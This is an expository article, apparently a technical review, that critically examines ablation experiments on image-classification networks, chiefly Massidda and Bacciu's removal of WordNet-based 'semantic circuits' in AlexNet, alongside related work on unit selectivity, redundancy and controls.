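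Nicolson and colleagues also argue that directions for the same concept in two layers are not equivalent, so a step along the earlier direction does not simply become a step along the later one. This may partly explain why the edge from "animal" to "animal" has a weight of only 0.114, less than a third of the weight from "vertebrate" to "animal".

### Two tests on two kinds of circuit

The influence test and the ablation test used different networks and different settings, and their circuits had different kinds of members:

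| | Clothing circuit | Animal circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
| Members | 27 single units | 16 learned directions |
| Concepts | 6 | 6 |
| Alignment threshold | recall above 0.3 | F1 above 0.5 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Test | ablation | influence between members |

The most important difference is between the circuits' members. A learned direction can combine every unit in its layer, with weights trained to match the concept as closely as possible. An F1 of 0.5 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.33, about eight times the usual threshold of 0.04 for single units. The animal directions therefore match their concepts far more closely than the clothing units need to, since a unit's recall does not fall when it also responds to other things.

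The positive weights in the animal circuit are therefore not evidence that the 27 clothing units influence one another, and the accuracy lost without the clothing units does not show that the network relies on the animal directions. Each test could also be run on the other kind of circuit, though Massidda and Bacciu do not report doing so in the body of their paper. The formula for the edge weight would apply to the clothing units unchanged, because a single unit is a direction with one non-zero weight. An experimenter could remove a learned direction by subtracting its component from the layer's activations.

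## What happened when whole circuits were removed

### The clothing circuit

To test the clothing circuit, Massidda and Bacciu switched off all 27 of its units at once in an AlexNet trained by the Places project, then remeasured top-5 accuracy on each of the 365 scene classes. The circuit's six concepts were "clothing", "garment", "trouser", "sweater", "shirt" and "jersey". As a control, they removed only the units matched to "jersey", the most popular concept in the circuit. For each removal, they list five classes and give the drops in accuracy as fractions, so 0.08 means eight percentage points.

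| Scene class | All 27 units removed | Only "jersey" units removed |
|---|---|---|
| clothing store | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| gift shop | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| dressing room | 0.05 | not listed |
| fabric store | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| closet | 0.03 | not listed |
| hardware store | not listed | 0.03 |
| castle | not listed | 0.02 |

The letters in the original caption do not match the tables, so a reader who follows them will mistake the larger drops for the control's results. The table headings must be right, because Massidda and Bacciu write in the text that the control did less damage. The paper is also inconsistent about which of WordNet's numbered meanings of "jersey" it used. The circuit diagram shows the third, but the control table's heading shows the first. The control presumably used the third, since only that meaning belongs to the circuit.

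Removing the circuit harmed the network only a little. The five drops add up to 25 points, which lowers the accuracy over all 365 classes by 25/365, or about 0.07 points, if every class counts equally. The body of the paper does not give the accuracy for clothing stores before the removal, but if it was near AlexNet's average of about 83%, the network still had the right answer among its top five for about three in four images of clothing stores. The circuit helps the network recognise clothing stores, but "pivotal" suggests that the network could not do so without it.

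The harm also looked selective. Four of the five classes are obviously linked to clothes or cloth. Massidda and Bacciu also show a histogram of the drops in all classes and conclude from it that the removal "significantly affects only a small number of semantically related classes". They report no statistical test in the body of the paper, so "significantly" probably means "noticeably".

### What the "jersey" control can show

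The units matched to "jersey" are part of the circuit, so removing the whole circuit also removes more units. Massidda and Bacciu do not say how many units matched "jersey". It is the most popular of six concepts across 27 units, so it must have at least five, and it has at most 26 because the two removals gave different results. If it has only five or six, the full removal was about five times as large, and one would expect it to do more damage whichever units it included.

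Massidda and Bacciu do not report a size-matched control in the body of the paper. Such a control would have to remove as many units from each layer as the circuit contains there, because AlexNet's layers differ greatly in size. The last convolutional layer has 256 units, while each of the two hidden fully connected layers has 4,096 in the standard version. Twenty-seven units are about a tenth of the convolutional layer but less than 1% of a fully connected one.

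Other comparisons would answer narrower questions:

| Set of units to remove | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| 27 random units, matched layer by layer | Does it matter which units are missing, or only how many? |
| 27 units matched to other related concepts, such as furniture | Do clothing units matter more to these classes than other units with recognisable labels? |
| The circuit without its "jersey" units | Do the other units do any damage by themselves? |
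| Clothing units that found no partner and joined no circuit | Does the grouping add anything to the labels? |

Only the last comparison is specifically about circuits. Any method that lists units with clothing labels would have found most of the same units, and removing those units would probably have caused a similar pattern of damage.

Still, removing the whole clothing circuit did more damage to places where people keep or change clothes than removing only the "jersey" units, which mainly hurt shops. If, as seems likely, each table lists the five worst-hit classes, dressing rooms lost at most 0.02 without the "jersey" units, because they are missing from that table, compared with 0.05 without the whole circuit. Closets also lost more without the whole circuit. One would expect this pattern if the other clothing units carry information about clothes in general.

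However, removing the whole circuit hurt recognition of fabric stores slightly less than removing only the "jersey" units did. The "jersey" units alone also account for five of the eight points lost on clothing stores and five of the six lost on gift shops.

### The aqueduct circuit

Massidda's slides from 2022 contain a second example from AlexNet, a circuit whose concepts include "passage", "tunnel" and "aqueduct". Removing it lowered the accuracy on some classes much further:

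| Scene class | Drop in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| aqueduct | 0.23 |
| viaduct | 0.19 |
| bridge | 0.11 |
| river | 0.10 |
| dining room | 0.05 |
| clothing store | 0.05 |

The word "pivotal" is easier to defend here than in the clothing experiment. The drop for aqueducts is almost three times the largest drop in that experiment, and the four classes with the largest drops are clearly related.

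Dining rooms and clothing stores have no obvious connection to tunnels, yet each lost 0.05 when the aqueduct circuit was removed. Clothing stores lost the same amount without the "jersey" units, which suggests that the class is fragile and loses a few points after many different removals. If a typical removal lowers clothing stores by 0.05, only 0.03 of their 0.08 drop can be attributed to the clothing circuit. Alternatively, the clothing and aqueduct circuits may share some polysemantic units, which respond to both clothes and tunnels. Removing random sets of units would help to decide between these explanations.

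There is evidence that removing either circuit does harm, and some evidence that the harm is selective. It is still unclear whether the harm is greater than in a control removal. Massidda and Bacciu also write that removing a circuit "in general" hurts a small number of related classes, but in the body of the paper they give figures for only one circuit and do not say how many they removed. Both examples come from AlexNet, although they also analysed ResNet and DenseNet. If they chose these two circuits because the results were easy to interpret, the evidence for a typical circuit may be less convincing.

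### How many of the drops could be chance

Chance matters more when each class has fewer photographs. Zhou and colleagues give 50 validation images per class, but then every drop would be a multiple of 0.02, and drops of 0.03 and 0.05 would be impossible. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, repeats the figure of 50 in its description but lists 36,500 validation images, which is 100 for each of the 365 classes. With 100 images, each photograph accounts for 0.01, so the drop for clothing stores means eight photographs rather than the four it would mean with 50. A larger set of images could also produce these figures after rounding, and chance would then matter less.

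A drop is a net figure, the number of photographs that the network stops getting right minus the number that it starts getting right. Suppose a removal has no real effect on a class but changes the outcome for a few of its photographs, and each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. If five outcomes change, the probability that all five are losses is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

Across 365 classes, this would happen 365/32 times, or in about 11 classes. Each would show a drop of 0.05 by chance alone.

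The same calculation works for other drops and other numbers of changes. The table gives the number of classes, out of 365, that would show at least the given drop by chance:

| Drop of at least | 5 changes per class | 10 changes per class | 20 changes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 68 | 63 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 | less than 0.001 |

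The published drops indicate which column is more realistic. If every class had five random changes, about 11 classes should have lost at least 0.05 when the clothing circuit was removed. Only three did, again assuming that the table lists the classes with the largest drops. A typical class therefore probably had fewer than five random changes, so the drop of 0.08 for clothing stores is hard to explain by chance. The drop of 0.06 for gift shops is also unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the drop of 0.05 for dressing rooms is less certain.

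The drops of 0.03 for fabric stores and closets are very weak evidence. Even with only three random changes per class, one class in eight, or about 46 in total, would lose 0.03. This leaves the claim with less support, because closets are one of the clearest examples of a related class. The drops for hardware stores and castles in the control are equally weak evidence.

In the aqueduct experiment, the drops for aqueducts and viaducts are unlikely to be due to chance in any column. The same is true of the drops for bridges and rivers, unless random changes were very common. The drops of 0.05 for dining rooms and clothing stores could be due to chance, in which case they would not be evidence against selectivity.

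The difference between the circuit and its control is harder to establish than the drops. It is three photographs for clothing stores and one for gift shops, and could easily disappear with a different set of validation images.

The pattern across classes is much less likely to be chance than the result for any single class. Suppose, generously, that 60 of the 365 classes are related to clothing because they are shops or places where people keep or change clothes. All five classes listed for the clothing circuit would then qualify, which would happen only about once in 9,600 random draws of five classes. For the "jersey" control, four of the five qualify, and the chance of drawing at least four is about one in 340. The damage therefore fell mainly on a certain kind of class. Random changes would not produce this pattern, but fragile classes could, if shops are easy to confuse with one another.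 The calculation also assumes that the experimenters did not pick the circuit because its results looked good.

### Three senses of "related"

Since Massidda and Bacciu do not define "related" for scene classes, at least three senses are in play.

Two concepts can be related because they are close in a taxonomy, or because they look alike without being the same kind of thing. They can also be related because one contains the other or often appears beside it, as with a clothing store and clothes.

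In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) examined which classes image networks treat as similar and found that the networks pick up all three kinds of link. One network, trained on 100 mostly object classes, linked arctic foxes with white wolves, which are close in the taxonomy and look alike. Another linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, although their closest shared category in WordNet is "object", three levels from the top. Filus and colleagues suggest that the network linked them because they often appear in the same photographs. In support, they note that the pictures contributing least to the link were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of the water. The same network linked coral reefs with boletes, a kind of mushroom, probably because both grow in clusters of similar shapes.

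The classes in the two ablation experiments also differ in how they relate to the removed units:

| Scene class | Link to the removed units | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| clothing store, dressing room, closet | These places contain clothes | Containment |
| fabric store | Rolls of cloth resemble clothes | Visual likeness |
| gift shop | It may sell T-shirts, and it looks like other shops | Containment or visual likeness |
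| aqueduct | "Aqueduct" is one of the circuit's own concepts | Taxonomic closeness |
| viaduct, bridge | They have arches and spans like an aqueduct's | Visual likeness |
| river | Bridges and aqueducts often cross rivers | Containment |
| hardware store, castle, dining room | None, or only a distant one | |

Viaducts had the second-largest drop, which a person could have predicted from photographs but not from WordNet, the taxonomy used to build the circuit. An aqueduct and a viaduct can look almost the same in a photograph, but WordNet classifies an aqueduct as a conduit, which is a kind of passage, and a viaduct as a bridge, which is a kind of structure. The two branches meet only at "artifact".

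The clothing experiment, too, supports the claim only if "related" includes places that contain clothes or look as though they do.

Using several senses of "related" at once makes selectivity too easy to find, because someone who already knows which classes lost accuracy can usually think of a link. Gift shops, for example, can be linked to clothing because they sell T-shirts. A drop for castles looks like noise in the clothing experiment, but it would have looked natural in the aqueduct experiment because castles have passages. A fair test has to fix the sense and the list of related classes before anyone sees the drops in accuracy.

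### Scoring relatedness in advance

Filus and colleagues describe three ways to calculate how similar two classes are, none of which requires removing any units:

1. *From the taxonomy.* They measure the distance between the two classes in WordNet, for example by counting the steps between them.
2. *From the network's weights.* The weights leading into a class's unit in the last layer form a list of numbers that serves as a template for the class. The cosine similarity of two templates is high when the same hidden units raise or lower both scores.
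3. *From the network's mistakes.* They count how often the network takes one class for the other and average the two directions. If it calls 12% of clothing stores department stores and 8% of department stores clothing stores, the similarity is 0.10.

The first method measures taxonomic closeness. The other two measure how similarly the network treats the classes, which can reflect visual likeness, shared objects or both. Filus and colleagues tested eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes. In networks whose class similarities followed the taxonomy more closely, the templates also better explained which classes the network confused. Most of the Mini-ImageNet classes are objects, and scene classes might behave differently.

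These methods would need two adjustments to work for a circuit. They compare classes with classes, but the circuit's concepts are objects, so an experimenter would have to choose a starting class, such as "clothing store", and score the others by their similarity to it. The weight-based method also risks circularity. If some of the 27 units are in the last hidden layer, their weights are part of the templates. Two classes could then score as similar because both rely on those units, and both would be classified less accurately when the units are removed. Leaving the circuit's units out of the templates would avoid this.

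Containment requires another kind of score, based on which objects appear in which scenes. One could take photographs labelled with both and calculate the share of each scene's photographs that show clothes. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (Guan, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) uses a more selective method, which combines such labels with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to find a scene's core concepts. A broad list contains the labelled concepts that ConceptNet also connects with the scene, and a narrow list keeps only those that distinguish it from other scenes. For a bedroom, the broad list includes the floor, walls, a lamp and a bed, while the narrow list is limited to things like the bed and nightstand. A clothing circuit should matter most to scenes that have clothes on the narrow list.

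The Places project also publishes a scene hierarchy and a list of indoor and outdoor classes, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of software projects. A hierarchy that groups shops together would help separate an effect on clothing from a general effect on shops. If clothing stores lose no more than other shops do, the missing clothes are a poor explanation for the loss.

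With a score in hand, the full test would take four steps:

1. Score all 365 classes for their relatedness to the circuit and mark the top 20, for example, as related.
2. Remove the circuit and subtract the average drop in the other 345 classes from the average drop in the related 20. This gap measures selectivity.
3. Remove 1,000 random sets of units, each with as many units from every layer as the circuit has, and calculate the same gap for each.
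4. Count how many random sets produce a gap at least as large as the circuit's. If only a few do, the circuit shows excess over control.

Averaging over 20 classes would also reduce the effect of chance. If the network changes its answer at random on about two photographs per class, the drop in a single class typically varies by about 1.4 points, while the average over 20 classes varies by only about 0.3.

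### Repetitions and later studies

Anyone could run this test, since the trained networks are public. Massidda and Bacciu also released their code, a library for matching units to concepts that includes versions of Network Dissection and TCAV. It is on GitHub as *rmassidda/bisturi*, with no packaged releases. The paper refers readers to supplementary materials for further results, including those on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. No other group seems to have published a replication of the circuit ablation.

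Later work has mostly developed other ways to link units to structured knowledge. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) labels hidden units from a very large set of concepts without needing pixel masks. A repeat of the experiment could use such labels to include concepts that Broden lacks.

d’Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, also connect units with a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. For each unit, they take the 20 inputs that activate it most and the 20 that activate it least. They then train a small decision tree to separate the two groups using facts from the graph. If the tree succeeds with only a few facts, those facts are a reasonable description of the unit.

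The study's networks classify biographies of painters and predict the energy of materials. It raises a doubt about circuits made of single units, although it is not a replication because it removed no units. In the materials network, decision trees with one question described the best single units less accurately than the best features that combined many units. In one layer, the average was 0.74 for single units and 0.85 for features from a clustering method. Circuits built from combinations of units might therefore match their concepts better than the 27 clothing units do.

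Guan and colleagues come closest to the original experiment because they switch off units in networks that classify scenes. They score each unit for each scene, raising the score when the unit responds to one of the scene's core concepts and lowering it when the unit responds to something else. For photographs that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, they set the highest-scoring units to zero, and accuracy fell. For photographs it had misclassified, they set the 20 lowest-scoring units to zero, and accuracy rose by about 1.3%. The paper's headline gain of over 26% comes from training an additional classifier, not from removing units.

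The directions of these two changes prove little, because accuracy can only fall on photographs that the network already classifies correctly and can only rise on those it misclassifies. Removing random units would change accuracy in the same directions, so the size of the effect has to be compared with a random control, and Guan and colleagues report none in the text. They do report that removing units chosen with the narrow list of core concepts had a larger effect than removing those chosen with the broad list. If both removals had the same number of units, this is some evidence that knowledge about scenes helps to pick out the units that matter for recognising them. But because Guan and colleagues choose a separate set of units for each scene and report overall accuracy, their results can't show whether removing one fixed group of units would harm related scenes more than unrelated ones.

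## What removing single units and class-chosen units shows

In 2018, four years before Massidda and Bacciu removed whole circuits, researchers began to argue about what ablation reveals in image networks. They first argued over whether a single unit that clearly represents something matters more than one that does not.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class. They averaged the unit's activity over the images of each class, then compared the highest of these averages, μmax, with the average over all the other classes, μrest:

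class selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest).

A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured performance over all classes together. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with how much performance dropped when it was removed (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. They warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

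Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes can hide severe damage to a few. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and measured how much accuracy dropped for each class. One unit in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Summed over the 365 classes, the overall drop is a net loss of about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of it.

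The bed unit was one of many that mattered to particular classes. Removing a unit that was active on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

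"Pivotal" suits the bed unit better than the clothing circuit, where removing all 27 units lowered accuracy on clothing stores by eight points. The two drops are not fully comparable, because Zhou and colleagues appear to use top-1 accuracy, which falls more easily than top-5. But the classes most affected by removing the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms, contain beds, so they are related to the unit in the same sense as in the clothing experiment.

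Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom were on the original team, responded that November in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They agreed that selectivity is related to the largest drop in any one class, but noted that the correlation is weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. A unit's clear label is therefore a poor guide to whether any class depends on it.

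Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a further reason for the original result. They ranked units by how much information each carried about the classes, then removed increasing numbers from the top or bottom of the ranking. Across a whole network, the ranking predicted damage poorly, but within a single layer, removing the highest-ranked units usually did the most harm. Both can be true because later layers have more informative units but also more spare ones, so a highly ranked unit usually comes from a layer that can lose it with little harm. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, and the relationship was weaker in those trained with batch normalization, a technique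 that rescales each unit's activity during training.

None of this settles whether units for a *concept* matter, because class selectivity is a different property. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that is equally active for all six animals and silent for vehicles detects animals perfectly, but its μmax is 1 and its μrest is 5/9, so its class selectivity is only

(1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9) = 0.29.

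Morcos and colleagues wrote that they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their results would extend to it. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against semantic circuits, whose units respond to features that several classes share.

### Random directions and predicted damage

The largest of 365 drops will often be sizeable by chance alone, and fragile classes may lose accuracy whichever unit is missing. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions in place of units. The fifth layer of AlexNet produces 256 numbers at each position, one per unit, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point. A random rotation describes the same point along new axes, each of which mixes all 256 units. Rotating back restores the original numbers, so accuracy does not change. To remove a random direction, they set one of the rotated coordinates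 to zero before rotating back:

a′ = Rᵀ D R a.

Here a is the list of 256 activations, R is the rotation, Rᵀ undoes it, and D sets one coordinate to zero and keeps the rest.

Chance and fragile classes inflate the largest class drop for random directions just as they do for units, but the drop was still generally smaller for random directions in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. Information that a particular class depends on is therefore more concentrated in single units than in arbitrary mixtures of units. The control does not show that the most affected class is related to what the unit responds to.

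In a second test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class would be hurt most by removing a given fifth-layer unit, based on the unit's alignment scores (IoU) with 1,198 concepts. They trained it on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others, which had started from different random weights. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of the test units.

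The fifth layers of the two networks contain 512 units in total, so this is 198 correct predictions. A classifier that used class selectivity instead got about 195 right, so knowing which objects a unit responds to was about as useful as knowing which classes activate it.

A uniform random guess would be right once in 365 times, or 0.27%, but that is too weak a baseline. If a few fragile classes are the worst hit for many different units, always guessing one of them could be right much more often, and the published results don't include that baseline. This test is still stronger than the clothing experiment in one respect, because the prediction is made before anyone looks at the damage. However, the prediction covers only the single worst-hit class, for one unit at a time.

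### Units chosen for one class

Zhou and colleagues also removed several units together, choosing them greedily for each class. They removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most, then repeated the choice in the network that remained. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

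Part of this gap comes from how they chose the units. A search for the units whose removal does the most damage will also pick some that only look important on the photographs used for the search, and the final measurement seems to have used the same photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on other images. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by the damage caused by removing each one alone. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

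| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. A network that never labelled a scene "ski resort" would score 50%. If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, since (63 + 100) / 2 is about 81. On the same assumption, it recognises about 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20.

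In the last row, accuracy is still 77.7% with only 20 units kept, so those 20 nearly suffice for the class in this layer. Removing a few units can't show this, because a large drop in accuracy means that the class needs those units, but it may need hundreds of others just as much. The same pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

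Small groups of units can therefore be pivotal for a class, but these groups differ from semantic circuits. Bau and colleagues chose units by how much removing them damaged one class, and then looked at their concepts. Massidda and Bacciu chose units by concept before measuring the damage. Snow, mountains, houses and trees lie in separate branches of WordNet, so a taxonomy would normally place their units in four different circuits, even though the ski resort class depends on all four. The clothing store class probably also depends on units for other concepts, such as shelves and shop windows. A circuit of clothing units would then hold only some of the units that the class depends on, which may be why removing it did so little damage.

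Bau and colleagues also found that the units that matched concepts most closely were among the most important for many classes, while units that were important for only one class matched concepts less well. This supports one part of the circuit claim. If a concept unit serves several classes, removing a group of such units should harm several classes, namely those in which the concept appears.

### Training networks to have less selective units

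All the experiments so far damaged a finished network. Such a network learned to use its units while they were present, so the damage shows that it depends on them, and leaves open whether it could have learned the task another way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term to it:

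loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity.

With a negative α, training pushes selectivity down, and with a positive α, it pushes selectivity up.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below it when selectivity decreased further. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network tested.

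The networks could have avoided the penalty by moving class information from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity, and these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for understanding networks. That goes too far if the aim is to understand a particular network. Although a network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, one that has a bed unit can lose 15 points on bedrooms when that unit is removed. The training experiment does show that such units are one solution among several, so a circuit found in one AlexNet need not exist in another network with the same accuracy. The experiment also leaves concept units largely untested, because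 it penalises class selectivity, and even a perfect animal detector scores low on that measure.

Damaged networks can also relearn. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of VGG-19, an object recognition network, and then trained it further. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was less than one percentage point below its original level. They repeated this cycle until they had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original. Calling a unit "pivotal" can therefore only mean that the network depends on it when the remaining weights are left unchanged.

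### Redundancy and compensation

Single-unit ablation can miss the importance of a concept that more than one unit represents. Suppose two units both respond to shirts and the later layers need only one of them. Performance drops only when both are removed, so an experimenter who removes one unit at a time might conclude that shirts do not matter. This is the best argument for removing whole circuits, since grouping units by concept should put such duplicates in the same circuit.

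Meyes and colleagues looked for duplicate units in their digit network by removing two at a time. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified when both were removed. They concluded that the two units represented the same features.

Another possible explanation is that the two units carry different information but both add to the correct class's lead. Suppose that class leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and the shirt and coat hanger units each contribute 2 points to the lead. Removing only one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right. Removing both puts the correct class 1 point behind, so the answer is wrong, and the joint loss in accuracy exceeds the sum of the single losses. Telling the two explanations apart would require the class scores as well as the accuracy.

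The clothing circuit allows a simple version of this test. The clothing store class lost five points without the "jersey" units and eight without the whole circuit. If removing only the other units causes a loss of less than three points, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, which would suggest either duplicates or a narrow lead. If the loss is more than three points, many of the same photographs depend on both groups.

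Removing a unit can also raise accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others. Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes usually improved slightly, and these had no obvious link to what the unit responded to. This can happen because the classes compete for the highest score. If a bed unit raises the "bedroom" score for a photograph of another room, removing the unit can let the correct class score highest. Such gains are another reason overall accuracy hides the effect of a removal.

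Training partly determines how concentrated the information is. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network could adapt by copying information to just enough units to survive the share dropped in training. To test this, they trained networks on digit images with random labels, which forces memorisation, and switched off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units during training. The networks withstood ablation up to about the share they had trained with, and their performance fell quickly beyond it.

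Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the fifth layer of AlexNet, switching off half of its units at each training step. The largest class drop became much smaller for all units in that layer, and far fewer units matched a concept. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, the largest class drops increased, so the dependence on particular units had moved down a layer. Adding batch normalization to all the convolutional layers also made single units less important to particular classes.

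Both effects limit how far the circuit results generalize. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used as their baseline already had dropout in its two hidden fully connected layers, as is standard for this design. If the network in the clothing experiment did too, any clothing units in those layers probably have partial copies elsewhere, so removing a few of them would do little damage. Most of the damage would then come from removing the circuit's convolutional units. ResNets rely on batch normalization, so a circuit of the same size might be less important there than in AlexNet.

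### Zero or the unit's average

Removing a unit means replacing its output with a constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that using the unit's average activity did significantly more damage than using zero. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few cases their fully connected networks performed slightly better with the average.

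One likely reason for the difference is how often a unit is active. Suppose a shirt unit has an activity of 10 in 5% of photographs and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes its activity in only 5% of the photographs, while setting it to 0.5 changes it in all of them and adds a weak shirt signal to those where the unit was inactive. If a unit's activity is near 10 in almost every photograph, its average is close to its usual value, so setting it to the average changes its activity less than setting it to zero.

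The choice of replacement value affects selectivity as well as total harm. Setting a rarely active unit to zero can only affect photographs in which it was active, so any damage must fall on classes that activate it. Replacing the unit's activation with its average can also reduce accuracy on classes that never activate it. An experimenter could run both versions on a circuit to see whether the gap between related and unrelated classes remains.

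### Whether similar classes suffer together

If related classes depend on the same units, removing those units should reduce accuracy on all of those classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern and did not consistently find it. They trained one small convolutional network on each of three ten-class datasets: handwritten digits, historical Japanese characters and items of clothing. After removing each unit in turn, they drew a map with one dot per unit, coloured by how selectively the unit's removal affected a given class. Similar classes did not necessarily produce similar maps, as some shared regions of the map and others had regions to themselves.

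This is only weak evidence against the circuit claim. Two classes count as "similar" here if their images lie close together in a two-dimensional summary of the data, which reflects how the images look. The scene classes in the clothing experiment are related because they contain the same objects, but digits contain no objects to share. Meyes and colleagues also compared the coloured maps by eye and removed single units for this test, so they could have missed shared dependence on duplicated features.

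Competition between classes could also hide the fact that two classes depend on the same unit. When the network must choose one of only ten classes, removing a unit may make it label some coats as pullovers and correctly label some pullovers that it used to call coats. Accuracy can then fall for one class and rise for the most similar class, even if both use the unit. Top-5 accuracy over 365 classes reduces this problem because two similar classes can both be among the five highest-scoring ones.

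The finding would be stronger if someone repeated it with scenes. An experimenter could remove units one at a time, list the drops for each class, and check whether the lists for "clothing store" and "closet" are more alike than those for two scenes with no objects in common. If they were no more alike, it would be hard to maintain that a shared set of clothing units supports both classes.

Meyes and colleagues also report a result that bears more directly on the clothing experiment. When they removed random halves of whole layers, some classes were affected far more than others. In the network for Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 points when units were removed from the first layer, while another lost only 0.4. Classes on which the intact network made more mistakes tended to lose more, with correlations of 0.6 for the characters, 0.48 for the clothing items and 0.26 for the digits.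 With only ten classes per network, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but all three suggest that some classes are fragile. The 365 scene classes would allow a much stronger test.

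## What removing clusters and category-selective units shows

Besides using WordNet, researchers have grouped units that are strongly connected, are active on the same images, or respond to one broad category, such as faces. If removing any of these groups harms performance on certain classes more than removing random units does, then organised groups matter even without a taxonomy to define them.

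### Clusters in the network's wiring

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how far separate groups of units carry out separate, recognisable sub-tasks, which they call local specialization. They used no concept labels to form the groups. Instead, they turned each network into a graph with one node per channel and gave the edge between two channels a weight in one of two ways:

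- *From the network's weights.* A small grid of weights connects a channel to each channel in the next layer. The edge weight is the sum of their absolute values, so this method needs no images.
- *From activations.* They ran images through the network, ranked the images by how strongly each unit responded, and correlated the rankings of every two units. The edge weight is the square of this correlation.

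Both methods ignore the sign, so a unit that suppresses another counts as being just as close to it as one that excites it.

An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the graph into a fixed number of clusters, 32 for the ImageNet networks. It looks for a division with a low normalised cut:

n-cut = ½ × sum over clusters of (edge weight leaving the cluster / total edge weight of its units).

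Suppose units A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. The edges A–B and C–D each have a weight of 5, and B–C has a weight of 1. Dividing the units into {A, B} and {C, D} cuts only the weakest edge. The total edge weights of the two units in each cluster are 5 and 6, which add up to 11, so the n-cut is ½ × (1/11 + 1/11) = 0.09. Separating A from the other three units would give ½ × (5/5 + 5/17) = 0.65, which is much worse. Finding the best division of a large graph exactly would take too long, so spectral clustering approximates it.

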